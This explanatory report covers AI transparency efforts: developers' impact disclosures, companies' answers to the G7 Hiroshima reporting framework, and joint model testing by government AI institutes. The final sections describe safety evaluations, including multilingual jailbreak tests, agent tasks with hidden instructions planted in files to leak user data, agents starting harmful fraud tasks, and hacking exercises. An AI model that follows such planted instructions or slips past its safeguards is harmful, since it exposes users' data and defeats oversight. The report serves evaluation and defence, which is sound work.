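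Howell and Ifayemi warned repeatedly against a "lowest common denominator", in which governments make their rules compatible by reducing them all to the weakest version. They recommended that the G7 make the Hiroshima code more detailed during Canada's presidency in 2025, that the EU consider other frameworks when writing its own code of practice, and that standards bodies prioritize common forms for describing datasets and models. Some of the people they consulted foresaw conflicts with other laws, since a duty to document personal data might conflict with a duty to hold as little of it as possible, but there was no consensus on this.

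The comparison soon went out of date. President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025, so its threshold no longer applied. The G7 continued its work through a questionnaire on the Hiroshima code, and the OECD is now analysing answers to a second version, according to *Inside AI risk management*. The EU wrote its code of practice and a template for its training-data summaries. Governments did add detail, as Howell and Ifayemi had hoped, but the EU and the G7 used separate forms.

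### What developers publish after release

Most of the documents in the comparison describe a model before or at its release. The Partnership on AI's next project concerned what happens afterwards. In 2025 Pratt and Tanjaya, in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, set out four practices for developers, which they divided into 18 smaller activities they call processes:

- Share information on usage, such as the countries and industries where people use a model and what they use it for.
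- Support and publish research on effects on society, including jobs, energy use and the spread of synthetic content.
- Report incidents and violations of the developer's policies, along with what it did about them.
- Share the feedback that users send and explain how the developer responds to it.

They found that developers often had the information but did not share it. For example, companies that ran their own services watched for abuse but seldom published summaries of what they found. Most developers let users send feedback, but few told the public what users had complained about. Anthropic was an early exception in sharing information about usage. Its Clio system has a model summarise conversations, leaving out identifying details, then groups similar ones so that staff can study the groups without reading individual chats.

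Pratt and Tanjaya attribute the silence partly to familiar obstacles, such as legal risk and usage records held by other firms that may not be free to share them. They add that no standard form existed, so each company could argue that someone else was responsible. They also note that the developer of an open model may never learn who is using it.

In the first follow-up, published in April 2026, the Partnership on AI reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to see how far 13 developers had adopted the four practices, now divided into 19 processes. *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026) lists the developers as Alibaba, the Allen Institute for AI, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI. Nine of them also appear in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. Cohere and Microsoft had declined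 to report to the index, but the review could include them because it relied on public material.

The review rates the progress of the leading developers in each practice separately from that of the rest.

| Practice | Leaders | Other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Usage information | Significant | Limited or moderate |
| Research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
| Incidents and policy violations | Moderate | Limited |
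| User feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

The published summary gives both ratings for the other developers' usage information. These ratings measure progress since 2025, so a developer that started from almost nothing could make significant progress and still disclose little. They are also broad judgements, which are harder for readers to check than the index's yes-or-no decisions. The Partnership on AI also has an interest in the result, because its members include Google, Meta and Microsoft.

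The more detailed findings show what developers measure and what they avoid measuring. The public now knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs. Developers have warned of risks to entry-level workers, for instance, but they have not published research on the treatment of the workers who help produce their training data. They report cases of child sexual abuse material, but the frequency of most other misuse remains unknown. Developers also collect feedback on security flaws more actively than on wider harms, perhaps because security flaws threaten their own systems and there are established procedures for reporting them.

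Anthropic's threat report of September 2026, a good example of what developers publish, described cases the company had disrupted, including a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) praise such cases for being specific, and argue that developers should decide whom a disclosure is for and what decisions it should inform. (Wallace works for the Partnership on AI, which is also a client of Allison-Hope.) The cases can help another developer or a security team recognise a similar threat, but a legislator who wants to know whether misuse is becoming more common needs a count that uses the same definitions every year and an estimate of how much the company misses.

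A report by the American standards agency NIST cited the Partnership on AI's 2025 study (*PAI annual report 2025*, 2026). In July 2026 the organisation announced a public "progress hub" and a new report to measure how companies put responsible AI into practice (*Partnership on AI Announces New Global Initiatives to Measure Progress in Responsible AI*, 2026). Neither the citation nor the hub obliges developers to publish anything. Interviews in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts* (2025) indicate that developers often give low priority to disclosing their data sources, their costs and the labour behind content moderation unless disclosure helps sell a product or a regulator requires it. Pratt and Tanjaya had reached a similar view of incentives, and recommended that governments consider mandatory rules where companies' interests conflict with the public's.

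## The G7 Hiroshima code and its reporting framework

The G7 has tried to get developers to disclose more without compelling them. In 2023 its governments agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, and since 2025 the OECD has published organisations' answers to a common questionnaire about how they follow the code. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon have taken part, so anyone can see how much these companies disclose when reporting is voluntary.

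### From the code to a questionnaire

The G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in that city in May 2023, when generative AI was spreading quickly. By December they had endorsed a set of principles for everyone involved in AI and a more detailed code for developers of the most advanced systems. The code lists 11 actions. Some concern safety and security, such as testing systems before release and protecting model weights. Others encourage developers to mark AI-generated content, support technical standards and work on problems such as climate change. Four bear directly on disclosure:

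- Action 3 is to report publicly on what a system can do, its limits, and the uses that do and don't suit it. Developers should publish a report for each significant new release, including the results of safety evaluations and red-teaming.
- Action 4 is to share information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments, researchers and civil society.
- Action 5 is to disclose policies for managing risk and protecting privacy.
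- Action 11 is to manage the quality of training data and protect personal data and intellectual property. The code mentions transparency as one possible way of doing this, but developers can follow it without publishing their sources.

Developers who follow the code therefore owe the public more information about what a model can do than about what it learned from.

At first the G7 had no way to tell whether anyone followed the code. In the Trento Declaration of March 2024, ministers committed to monitoring it, and the G7 asked the OECD to work out how. The OECD drafted a questionnaire and tested it with 20 organisations from ten countries between 9 July and 6 September 2024, according to the British government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD then revised it to reduce overlap with other reporting schemes and launched the reporting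 framework on 7 February 2025.

Companies helped write the questions they would later answer under the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reporting framework. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) lists 17 organisations that contributed, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Their involvement probably made the questions more practical, but it also gave them a chance to steer the OECD towards questions they could answer with material they had already published. Even so, fewer than half of the 17 filed a report in the first year (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, 2026).

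### The 39 questions

The first version has seven sections, which the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* sets out in full.

| Section | Questions | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | Testing, outside experts, incident reports |
| 2. Risk management and security | 8 | Safeguards, data quality, copyright, privacy |
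| 3. Transparency reporting | 5 | Public documents, evaluation results, sources of training data |
| 4. Governance and incidents | 8 | Internal responsibility, staff training, sharing of incident information |
| 5. Content authentication | 2 | Notices to users, watermarks and labels |
| 6. Research on safety and society | 4 | Investment in reducing risks |
| 7. Human and global interests | 4 | Public benefits, education, work with communities |

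The third section is the most relevant to the deficits in foundation models. In it, organisations state what their public documentation covers, how they share the results of risk evaluations, and whether they provide "information about the sources of data used for the training" of their systems, "as appropriate". In the second section, they answer the question "How does your organization protect intellectual property, including copyright-protected content?" Organisations answer every question in their own words and at any length, except one yes-or-no question about whether they use incident reports.

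None of the 39 questions requires an organisation to disclose a model's size, training computation, dataset size, energy use or train-test overlap, and an organisation could answer them all without naming a model. Bogen and colleagues explain that the framework is meant to give a view of the whole institution, which documents about individual models often lack. This can be useful, as when OpenAI disclosed that a Deployment Safety Board it had set up with Microsoft reviewed some of its launches. But many questions ask only whether an organisation does something, and Bogen and colleagues found that these drew general answers. For instance, companies wrote that they had privacy policies but said little about how they kept personal details out of training data.

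### Two answers about training data

OpenAI and Anthropic filed their first reports on 15 April 2025. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the question about sources of training data in two sentences, which state that the company provides general information in its system cards and keeps it "at a high level" because of trade secrets. It also links to 12 cards and addenda. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers in one sentence, which refers readers to a section of the Transparency Hub on its website.

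The companies' system cards describe training data in more detail than the framework filings do. OpenAI released its o3 model the day after it filed. In the o3 system card, as quoted by Stanford CRFM, OpenAI lists three kinds of source: public information on the internet, information it gets through partners, and material that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. Anthropic released Claude 4 the following month with a somewhat more detailed card. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the company used public web data up to March 2025, non-public data from third parties, work by labelling firms and paid contractors, data from users who had opted in, and data it generated itself. It also described its web crawler, which follows websites' instructions about automated copying. The scorers of the Foundation Model Transparency Index gave Anthropic a point for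 describing how it acquired its data and gave OpenAI none.

The companies disclose what kinds of material they used, and OpenAI says it considers the details commercially sensitive. Neither the answers nor these descriptions reveal which publishers supplied data, how much came from users, or whether a particular book was included. OpenAI's answer also omits the sourcing of annotation (labelling and improving data), which the question covers. Yet both companies met the terms of the question, because each provides some information about its sources and can decide for itself how much is "appropriate".

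OpenAI was more forthcoming about copyright. It wrote that it removes web domains it has identified as hosting pirated content, lets website owners opt out of training, and trains its models to refuse requests to recite copyrighted works. An author with a website can use the opt-out. The statement about pirated content is harder to use because OpenAI did not say when it began removing those domains or whether earlier models were trained on them, which are the facts that matter in a lawsuit. Anthropic again referred readers to its hub and to the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

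The answers about evaluation differ in the same way. Anthropic gave only a link, while OpenAI reported that more than 100 outside red-teamers, who between them spoke 45 languages, had tested GPT-4o before its launch, some of them on early versions. OpenAI also named METR and Apollo Research as independent testers of its models. Its answer shows that it made an effort, but a reader would have to consult the system cards to learn what the testers found.

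More than 30 of Anthropic's 39 answers only refer readers to the company's own web pages. Its report has ten pages, compared with 23 for Amazon, 28 for Google, 30 for OpenAI and 60 for Microsoft, according to the appendix by Bogen and colleagues. Length is a poor measure of openness, and linking is sensible for a company that faces several reporting schemes, because it can update one set of pages instead of rewriting the same answers for each. But the company can change those pages after it files, so anyone who wants to know how its practices have changed since April 2025 needs an archived copy of the website. This defeats much of the purpose of a dated report. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies answer in the form itself, even if they only paste in existing text, and briefly explain what each link contains.

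### What the first reports showed

The OECD published the first reports, from 19 organisations, in April 2025. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists the organisations, which included the large American developers, several Japanese telecommunications companies, small consultancies and a preparatory school in South Korea.

In September 2025 the OECD analysed the reports it had received by then, which came from 20 organisations according to the abstract of *How are AI developers managing risks?* A later OECD page, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, gives the number of reports analysed as 25. This seems to be the total for the whole year, because five of the 25 reports in the OECD's register for 2025 date from October or later, after the analysis came out.

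The OECD found that large technology companies tended to consider risks to society as a whole and had more advanced methods of evaluation. Developers of highly capable models had set thresholds at which they would add safeguards, and many organisations used AI tools to help test their systems. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but only some larger firms were testing watermarks and similar techniques. According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, which summarises the analysis, organisations worked with governments and universities more than with civil society.

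Participating companies that serve consumers published model cards and reports, while those that sell to other businesses mostly shared information through contracts. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, an early look at the first 19 reports, calls disclosure of training data "inconsistent" and finds that some open-weight models have thorough documentation, while business suppliers are often less forthcoming. This seems to contradict the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which companies that sell to businesses scored highest. However, the index's top two companies, IBM and Writer, have never filed a report with the OECD, whose participants include many telecommunications and service companies.

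All these findings come from what organisations wrote about themselves, so they show only that developers described steps to make their systems more robust and secure. In its press release, the OECD (2025) made the stronger claim that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to do so.

Bogen and colleagues, from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, give a more critical account. They reviewed the 24 reports filed by late November 2025, surveyed 110 people who work on AI, and interviewed some of the framework's designers and users. Few organisations clearly separated what they already did from what they planned. The organisations described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or test scores, so readers could not judge whether the work was effective. About a third relied heavily on links, and a similar share answered some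 questions by referring back to earlier answers.

The reports were also hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of specific models, and one concentrated on its models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers, which use AI systems rather than build them. *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025) likewise attributes some of the variation to the form's lack of structure.

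Bogen and colleagues find that companies under intense public scrutiny may give less detail than others, even though they have the staff to provide it, and may rely instead on documents they have chosen to publish elsewhere. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one of the researchers has since joined Amazon's cloud business, but neither connection seems to have softened the criticism.

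### What participants gained

Ema and colleagues interviewed staff at 11 of the first 19 participants, seven of them Japanese and four American, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Some interviewees wanted to show governments that they were ready for regulation, while others wrote for business customers, investors or the public. Many also said the process had helped inside the company, because people in different departments had to coordinate, agree on terms and clarify who was responsible for what in order to answer the questions.

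To prepare their reports, some companies mainly reorganised information they had already published, while others had to collect it from scratch. Several Japanese companies found it hard to explain the exercise to all the departments concerned. Many interviewees did not know what some questions were for or how much detail to give. Salesforce is more enthusiastic in *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, an article on the OECD's website.

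The reported benefits are believable, although the people who described them chose to take part and mostly wrote the reports themselves. These benefits go mainly to the company. Better internal coordination helps outsiders only if it leads the company to manage its risks better, and nobody has yet measured whether it does.

At a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, Ema and colleagues presented possible criteria for judging the reports, with a sample ranking. This would have helped outsiders, but several participants strongly objected because they feared that ranking would put honest companies at a disadvantage and discourage companies from joining. The first fear has some basis, because a company that admits a weakness could rank below one that writes smoothly about its strengths. But if nobody can compare the reports, a company with much better practices than its competitors gets little credit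 for them. Bogen and colleagues add that companies may resist comparison because it would expose gaps in their practices. The OECD could compare specific facts instead, such as whether each developer published red-teaming results for its latest model. Readers would probably find that more useful than an overall ranking.

### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a second version of the framework in Paris on 28 May 2026, after testing it with organisations from seven countries. It distinguishes between model developers, application developers and deployers so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. The form is simpler and more structured than the first version, takes account of AI agents, and lets organisations refer to tools in an existing OECD catalogue. The OECD (2026) hopes to attract small and medium-sized enterprises in particular.

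The new roles address a problem with the first version. TELUS Digital, a Canadian service company, had marked several sections as not applicable because it did not deploy advanced AI systems. Small suppliers struggled to answer questions about training data when the company whose model they used held that information. Companies that both built and used AI did not know which role to write about.

More than 50 organisations pledged to complete the new form, but by 19 November 2026 only about 20 of them had a 2026 report in the OECD register. Amazon and Mistral were among those that had not yet filed. Anthropic filed a report although it was not on the list of pledges.

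| Developer | Filed in 2025 | Pledged for version 2.0 | Filed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mistral | No | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | No | No |
| xAI | No | No | No |

Amazon may simply be slow. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* lists it among the companies that had pledged to join the first round. Amazon filed its report for that round on 31 October 2025, more than six months after the other large American developers. Meta's absence is more notable because it helped design the framework.

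The number of reports rose from 25 in 2025 to 35 in the first eleven months of 2026. Ten of the new reports came from organisations in France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026 and had no participants in 2025. Sixteen of the 25 organisations from 2025 appear to have filed again. Among the 19 newcomers, Cohere is the only well-known developer of foundation models.

Fewer of the developers that matter most for foundation model transparency are now reporting, at least for now. Of the 13 companies scored in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, five (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) filed reports with the OECD in 2025, and apparently only three did in 2026. Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek are not eligible, because participants must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership, or that has adopted the OECD's recommendation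 on AI.

The OECD set a deadline of 1 September 2026 for reports to be included in its next analytical review. By early December it had begun a series of articles about the reports with *Inside AI risk management*. *Governing agentic AI* followed, covering how organisations oversee AI agents. The full review does not seem to have appeared yet.

### Who checks the answers

Each organisation is solely responsible for the accuracy of the report it files. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* says that officials check whether the organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links, but do not assess the report's substance. The OECD displays participants' names and logos on its website but states that a listing neither endorses an organisation's practices nor certifies that it follows the code.

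Organisations must confirm that their answers are true to the best of their knowledge, and the OECD may delist any that give inaccurate information or act inconsistently with their reports. But officials do not look for inaccuracies, so a journalist, researcher or former employee would usually have to find them first. False statements could also cause companies trouble with investors or consumer-protection authorities. The OECD accepts vague answers, which carry much less risk.

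Anthropic's first report shows that an accurate answer can reveal little. One question lists several kinds of information that an organisation's public documents might include, such as the results of risk evaluations and red-teaming, and Anthropic answered that its documents included all of them. It did publish risk evaluations with Claude 4 the following month, but its answer does not show how complete the published results were. METR's later reviews revealed how much the public version of a risk report can omit.

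The OECD could check a handful of answers each year without becoming an auditor. Its rules already allow it to request supporting information that it will not publish, and the checks would give companies a reason to prepare all their answers more carefully. Bogen and colleagues propose a measure that would take even less effort, in which organisations would state whether an independent auditor has reviewed any part of the report, who did it, when, and with what result. Readers could then tell which parts had been checked, and companies would have to disclose if none had been.

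Annual reports also go out of date quickly. OpenAI released o3 a day after its first report, and GPT-6.2 several weeks after its second, which the OECD published on 2 October 2026. This matters more for answers about testing than for answers about company policy, which changes slowly. Bogen and colleagues suggest that a serious incident or a large jump in capability should trigger an update.

### More participants or closer scrutiny

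The OECD has good reasons to look beyond the largest developers. The participants in 2026 include the Paris public transport operator RATP, the advertising company Criteo and the legal research service Jus Mundi. Such organisations can describe, in ways the original developer cannot, how they use AI and what goes wrong. A hospital or school choosing between two small suppliers may also have little information beyond the suppliers' own reports, since an index of leading developers is unlikely to cover either one.

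Wider participation could even put pressure on upstream developers. A small firm that tries to explain how it manages the quality of training data may discover that its supplier has never given it the information it needs. If enough customers ask for the same information, the supplier has a commercial reason to provide it. Bogen and colleagues recommend that governments and large buyers consider the reports when they choose suppliers, which would strengthen this incentive.

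The OECD risks measuring success by the number of participants. A consultancy with fewer than ten employees and OpenAI each count as one report, although a fault in OpenAI's models could affect far more people. In its launch announcement, the OECD emphasised the pledges, the simpler process and the extension "beyond large model developers". Questions that a small firm can answer in an afternoon are unlikely to draw much new information from a company with a large safety department. Bogen and colleagues had foreseen this problem and suggested a separate, lighter framework for organisations with limited capacity, so that the OECD would not have to lower its expectations for everyone else.

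The OECD instead kept a single framework with separate roles. This could work just as well if model developers face harder questions than deployers, including some that require numerical answers. It would also help if the OECD analysed model developers as a separate group, because an average across 35 organisations, most of which have never trained a large model, would reveal very little about the five or so that train the most capable ones.

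Still, small firms did not cause the thin answers from large ones. OpenAI and Anthropic responded to the first version of the framework, before the OECD simplified it. The wording of the questions let them answer briefly, and they had no reason to expect that anyone would check. Restricting the framework to the largest developers would have changed neither, and the G7 could not have made Meta or xAI join. Developers that sell their models in the EU have legal duties on some of the same subjects, and the OECD's *Bridging frameworks* compares the two sets of requirements. The OECD warns participants that filing a voluntary report does not count as complying with any other framework.

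## Joint testing by government AI institutes and the International AI Safety Report

The OECD publishes what companies report about themselves without checking it. Some governments have instead set up institutes that test models directly, and since late 2024 a network of these institutes has run joint tests to compare methods. The results show how much a score can change when competent people run the same test in slightly different ways.

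### The network

Officials launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the members signed a mission statement and that the launch brought more than $11 million for research into AI-generated content. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their main aim is to develop mutually recognised methods of measuring advanced AI.

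In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The American and British institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names, becoming the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the AI Security Institute (AISI). The network kept its ten members and met again in Seoul in 2026. It has no power over developers, although the EU's AI Office, unlike most members, is also a regulator.

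The network has published three joint tests.

| Date | Models | Subject | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Mathematics, reading comprehension, knowledge in 14 languages | Singapore, UK, US |
| Early 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, UK |
| Mid-2025 | Two unnamed models in each part | AI agents: fraud and data leaks in nine languages, and hacking exercises | The same nine |

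### One model, three scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They chose an open-weight model and fairly easy benchmarks because they wanted to study the testing process more than the model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the exercise.

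One benchmark was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. All three institutes showed the model eight solved examples and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight. Yet the model scored 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the British one and 89.9% in Singapore's. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the model apparently got about 130 wrong in Singapore's test and fewer than 50 in the American one.

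The institutes shared their code and the model's answers, and traced the difference to the limit on answer length and to parsing, in which a program picks the final answer out of the model's text. Suppose the correct answer is 18 and the model ends with "so she earns $18 a day". A program that expects the text to end with a number will mark this wrong. If the length limit cuts the model off before that sentence, the program has no answer to find. After the institutes aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, or about 83 more correct answers from the same model.

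The institutes needed each other's code and records to find this fault, which no one could have found from the published scores alone. Most developers keep such material private.

The institutes deliberately used different prompts on another benchmark, SQuAD2.0, which consists of questions about passages of text, including some that the passages don't answer. The model scored 73.3 when the British institute gave it basic instructions and no examples, and 77.5 when Singapore's institute added four examples. It scored 82.7 when the American institute spent extra time refining detailed instructions and had the model reason before answering.

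The score here is F1, which combines precision (P), the share of words in the model's answer that belong to the correct one, with recall (R), the share of the correct answer's words that the model gives:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the correct answer is "Duke of Normandy" and the model replies "William, Duke of Normandy", precision is 3/4, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.86. An instruction to answer in as few words as possible can therefore raise the score without making the model better at reading. None of the three results is wrong. The British result is probably closer to what a casual user would get, while the American result is probably closer to what a determined user could get. But a company that compared its own carefully prompted score with a competitor's plainly prompted one could gain nine points without having a better model.

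The American institute also tested the model's knowledge in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The worked examples were all in English, which may have widened the gap.

### Ten languages

The network next tested whether models' safeguards work outside English. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) gave the first results in February 2025, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives a full account. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English, and in part from Japanese, into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking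 (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules). Singapore ran two models in all ten languages, and an AI judge and human speakers then decided separately whether each answer was acceptable.

Human evaluators judged an average of 85.1% of the better model's answers acceptable, and 73.7% of the other's. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English, but none fell more than about 10–15% behind. Safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of the models handled only about half of these prompts acceptably. On privacy, both models unexpectedly did worse in English than in several other languages.

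The AI judge's ratings differed from the human ratings on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. If most of those errors went in the same direction, they could shift a model's score by more than the gap between English and the other languages. A test scored only by the AI judge could therefore miss a weakness in Japanese or show one that doesn't exist.

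The judge most often erred because an answer included a warning. For instance, someone asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The model explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted this answer as factual and suitably cautious, but the human reviewer rejected it because it helped the person go ahead with the test.

The human reviewers were an imperfect standard too. Most languages had only a few reviewers, and some changed their minds when they reread an answer. The Canadian team, which assessed Cantonese answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, found that some prompts no longer tested anything. One prompt meant to test piracy involved copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the poem's Canadian copyright had expired in 2016.

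Vij and colleagues name the two models but do not say which result belongs to which. They write that both have between 20 and 30 billion parameters. That fits Gemma 2, which has 27 billion, but Mistral gives 123 billion for the version of Mistral Large whose weights it published. Readers can't be sure which Mistral model the institutes tested, a basic detail that the network now tells other evaluators to report.

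### AI agents

The third joint test appeared in July 2025 at the network's meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). It tested agents that use tools such as email or a web browser. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts.

Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools so that the agents could not cause real harm. Some tasks were openly malicious, while others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a hidden instruction in a file to send the user's data to a stranger. The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%.

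These low scores reflect more than dangerous behavior, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or, in some cases, if it couldn't work the tools. In Farsi, the agents often began a harmful task but could not finish it because they handled the translated tools badly. The Canadian reviewers concluded that the models would probably become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable in it. With only 156 tasks, a score of 46% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so differences of a few points between languages may be due to chance.

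Judging agents was harder than judging conversations. The reviewers had to follow a whole sequence of actions, and two AI judges disagreed with them on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. The judges were usually too lenient. In one case they classified a task as harmless even though the agent had been told to move money from stolen accounts.

The UK led the other part of the joint testing, in which the British, Australian and EU institutes ran hacking exercises. They used two benchmarks, Intercode and the harder Cybench. The choice of benchmark affected the results more than anything else, so readers need to know which one a success rate comes from. Model E, for example, solved 67.5% of the exercises in Intercode but only 10.5% of those in Cybench.

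The institutes then changed one setting at a time. Doubling the limit on how much text an agent could process, from 2.5 million tokens to 5 million, hardly helped. The statistical analysis found no significant effect from changing the prompts, although prompting had made such a difference to the reading test in 2024. Temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next word, had a large effect on one model. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut Model E's average Intercode score by 39%, while Model F, whose other settings limited the randomness, changed little. (The closing list of findings reverses the two models, apparently by mistake.)

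Faults in the tests also lowered the scores. The instructions for one exercise gave the wrong name for a file, encrypt.txt instead of encrypt.py, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of missing files, timeouts and similar problems in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. A better model might have worked around these problems, but the scores probably understate what the two models could do, which is a more serious error than overstating it when the purpose of a test is to find out whether a model is dangerous.

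### Who ran the tests

A government that takes part in a joint test may not be able to repeat it alone. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined each member's role in the three tests and found that the institutes leading each test also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent test, and translated and assessed answers in Kiswahili, but no document shows that it ran a model. No document shows that Canada ran one either, so national wealth doesn't fully explain the difference in roles. The records don't show whether either country wanted a larger role.

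In the agent test, the AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India is not a member of the network, and Kenya had no control over the scoring software. The people most likely to notice the judges' mistakes therefore had little power to correct them. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. That would also help the public, because a second institute can confirm a result only if it can run the test.

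Adan and colleagues found no further joint test by the whole network after July 2025. But South Korea and Singapore jointly tested whether agents leak sensitive data during ordinary tasks, as described in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026). Neither of the network's last two reports lists the United States as a participant, though the hacking test used software that CAISI had written.

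The network has since focused on written guidance. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that members agreed evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable, but left open what evaluators should share or withhold. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first full guidance document at the meeting in Seoul.

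*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, addresses several problems from the joint tests. It advises evaluators always to score different models' answers in the same way. They may vary the prompts to find the most each model can do, but they should record every change and its effect. They should also check an AI judge against human judgements on a sample of answers. The advice is sound, and a reader could use it to question a developer's published score, but it is voluntary and covers only automated tests of models. It leaves out agents, attacks on safeguards and the interpretation of results, which are among the hardest parts of assessing an advanced model.

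### Access before release

The two joint tests with named models used models that anyone could download. Some institutes also test models before release, under separate agreements with the developers. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, after earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that developers also supply versions with weaker safeguards. Testers can then find out what a model can do when it doesn't refuse, which matters because attackers often find ways past refusals.

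According to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*, the agreements also cover testing after release, and CAISI renegotiated the two older ones to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. That total does not show which models raised concerns or whether any developer changed anything as a result.

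Even the rules for testing can be secret. On 3 August 2026 the White House announced that it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reports that the White House did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or when companies would start using it. The White House had still not published the framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared.

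Access also depends on politics. In September 2026 the White House wanted American officials to review new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before Britain's AISI could test them, on the grounds that both companies are American (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had also declined, for the second time in a month, to submit a model to AISI (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). By 11 October the administration had reversed its position, according to a Telegraph report cited in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Even Britain, which runs one of the best-known institutes in the network, could lose access to the most important models within weeks because of a request from another government.

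### What governments learn and the public doesn't

Confidential testing has the same drawback as other private disclosure: it informs governments but not the public. It also makes the institutes' work hard to check. Singapore's low mathematics score looked plausible until two other institutes compared it with their own. If one institute makes a similar mistake in a secret test of an unreleased model, the officials who rely on the result may never find out.

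The best argument for confidential testing is that some checks can't be done in public. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which Canada's AI institute wrote for the country's industry ministry (ISED), gives three reasons. Test questions about weapons could help attackers, full accounts of successful jailbreaks could do the same, and published questions may end up in training data. An institute can keep a set of questions secret for years and use it to test models from one company after another, which no public benchmark allows.

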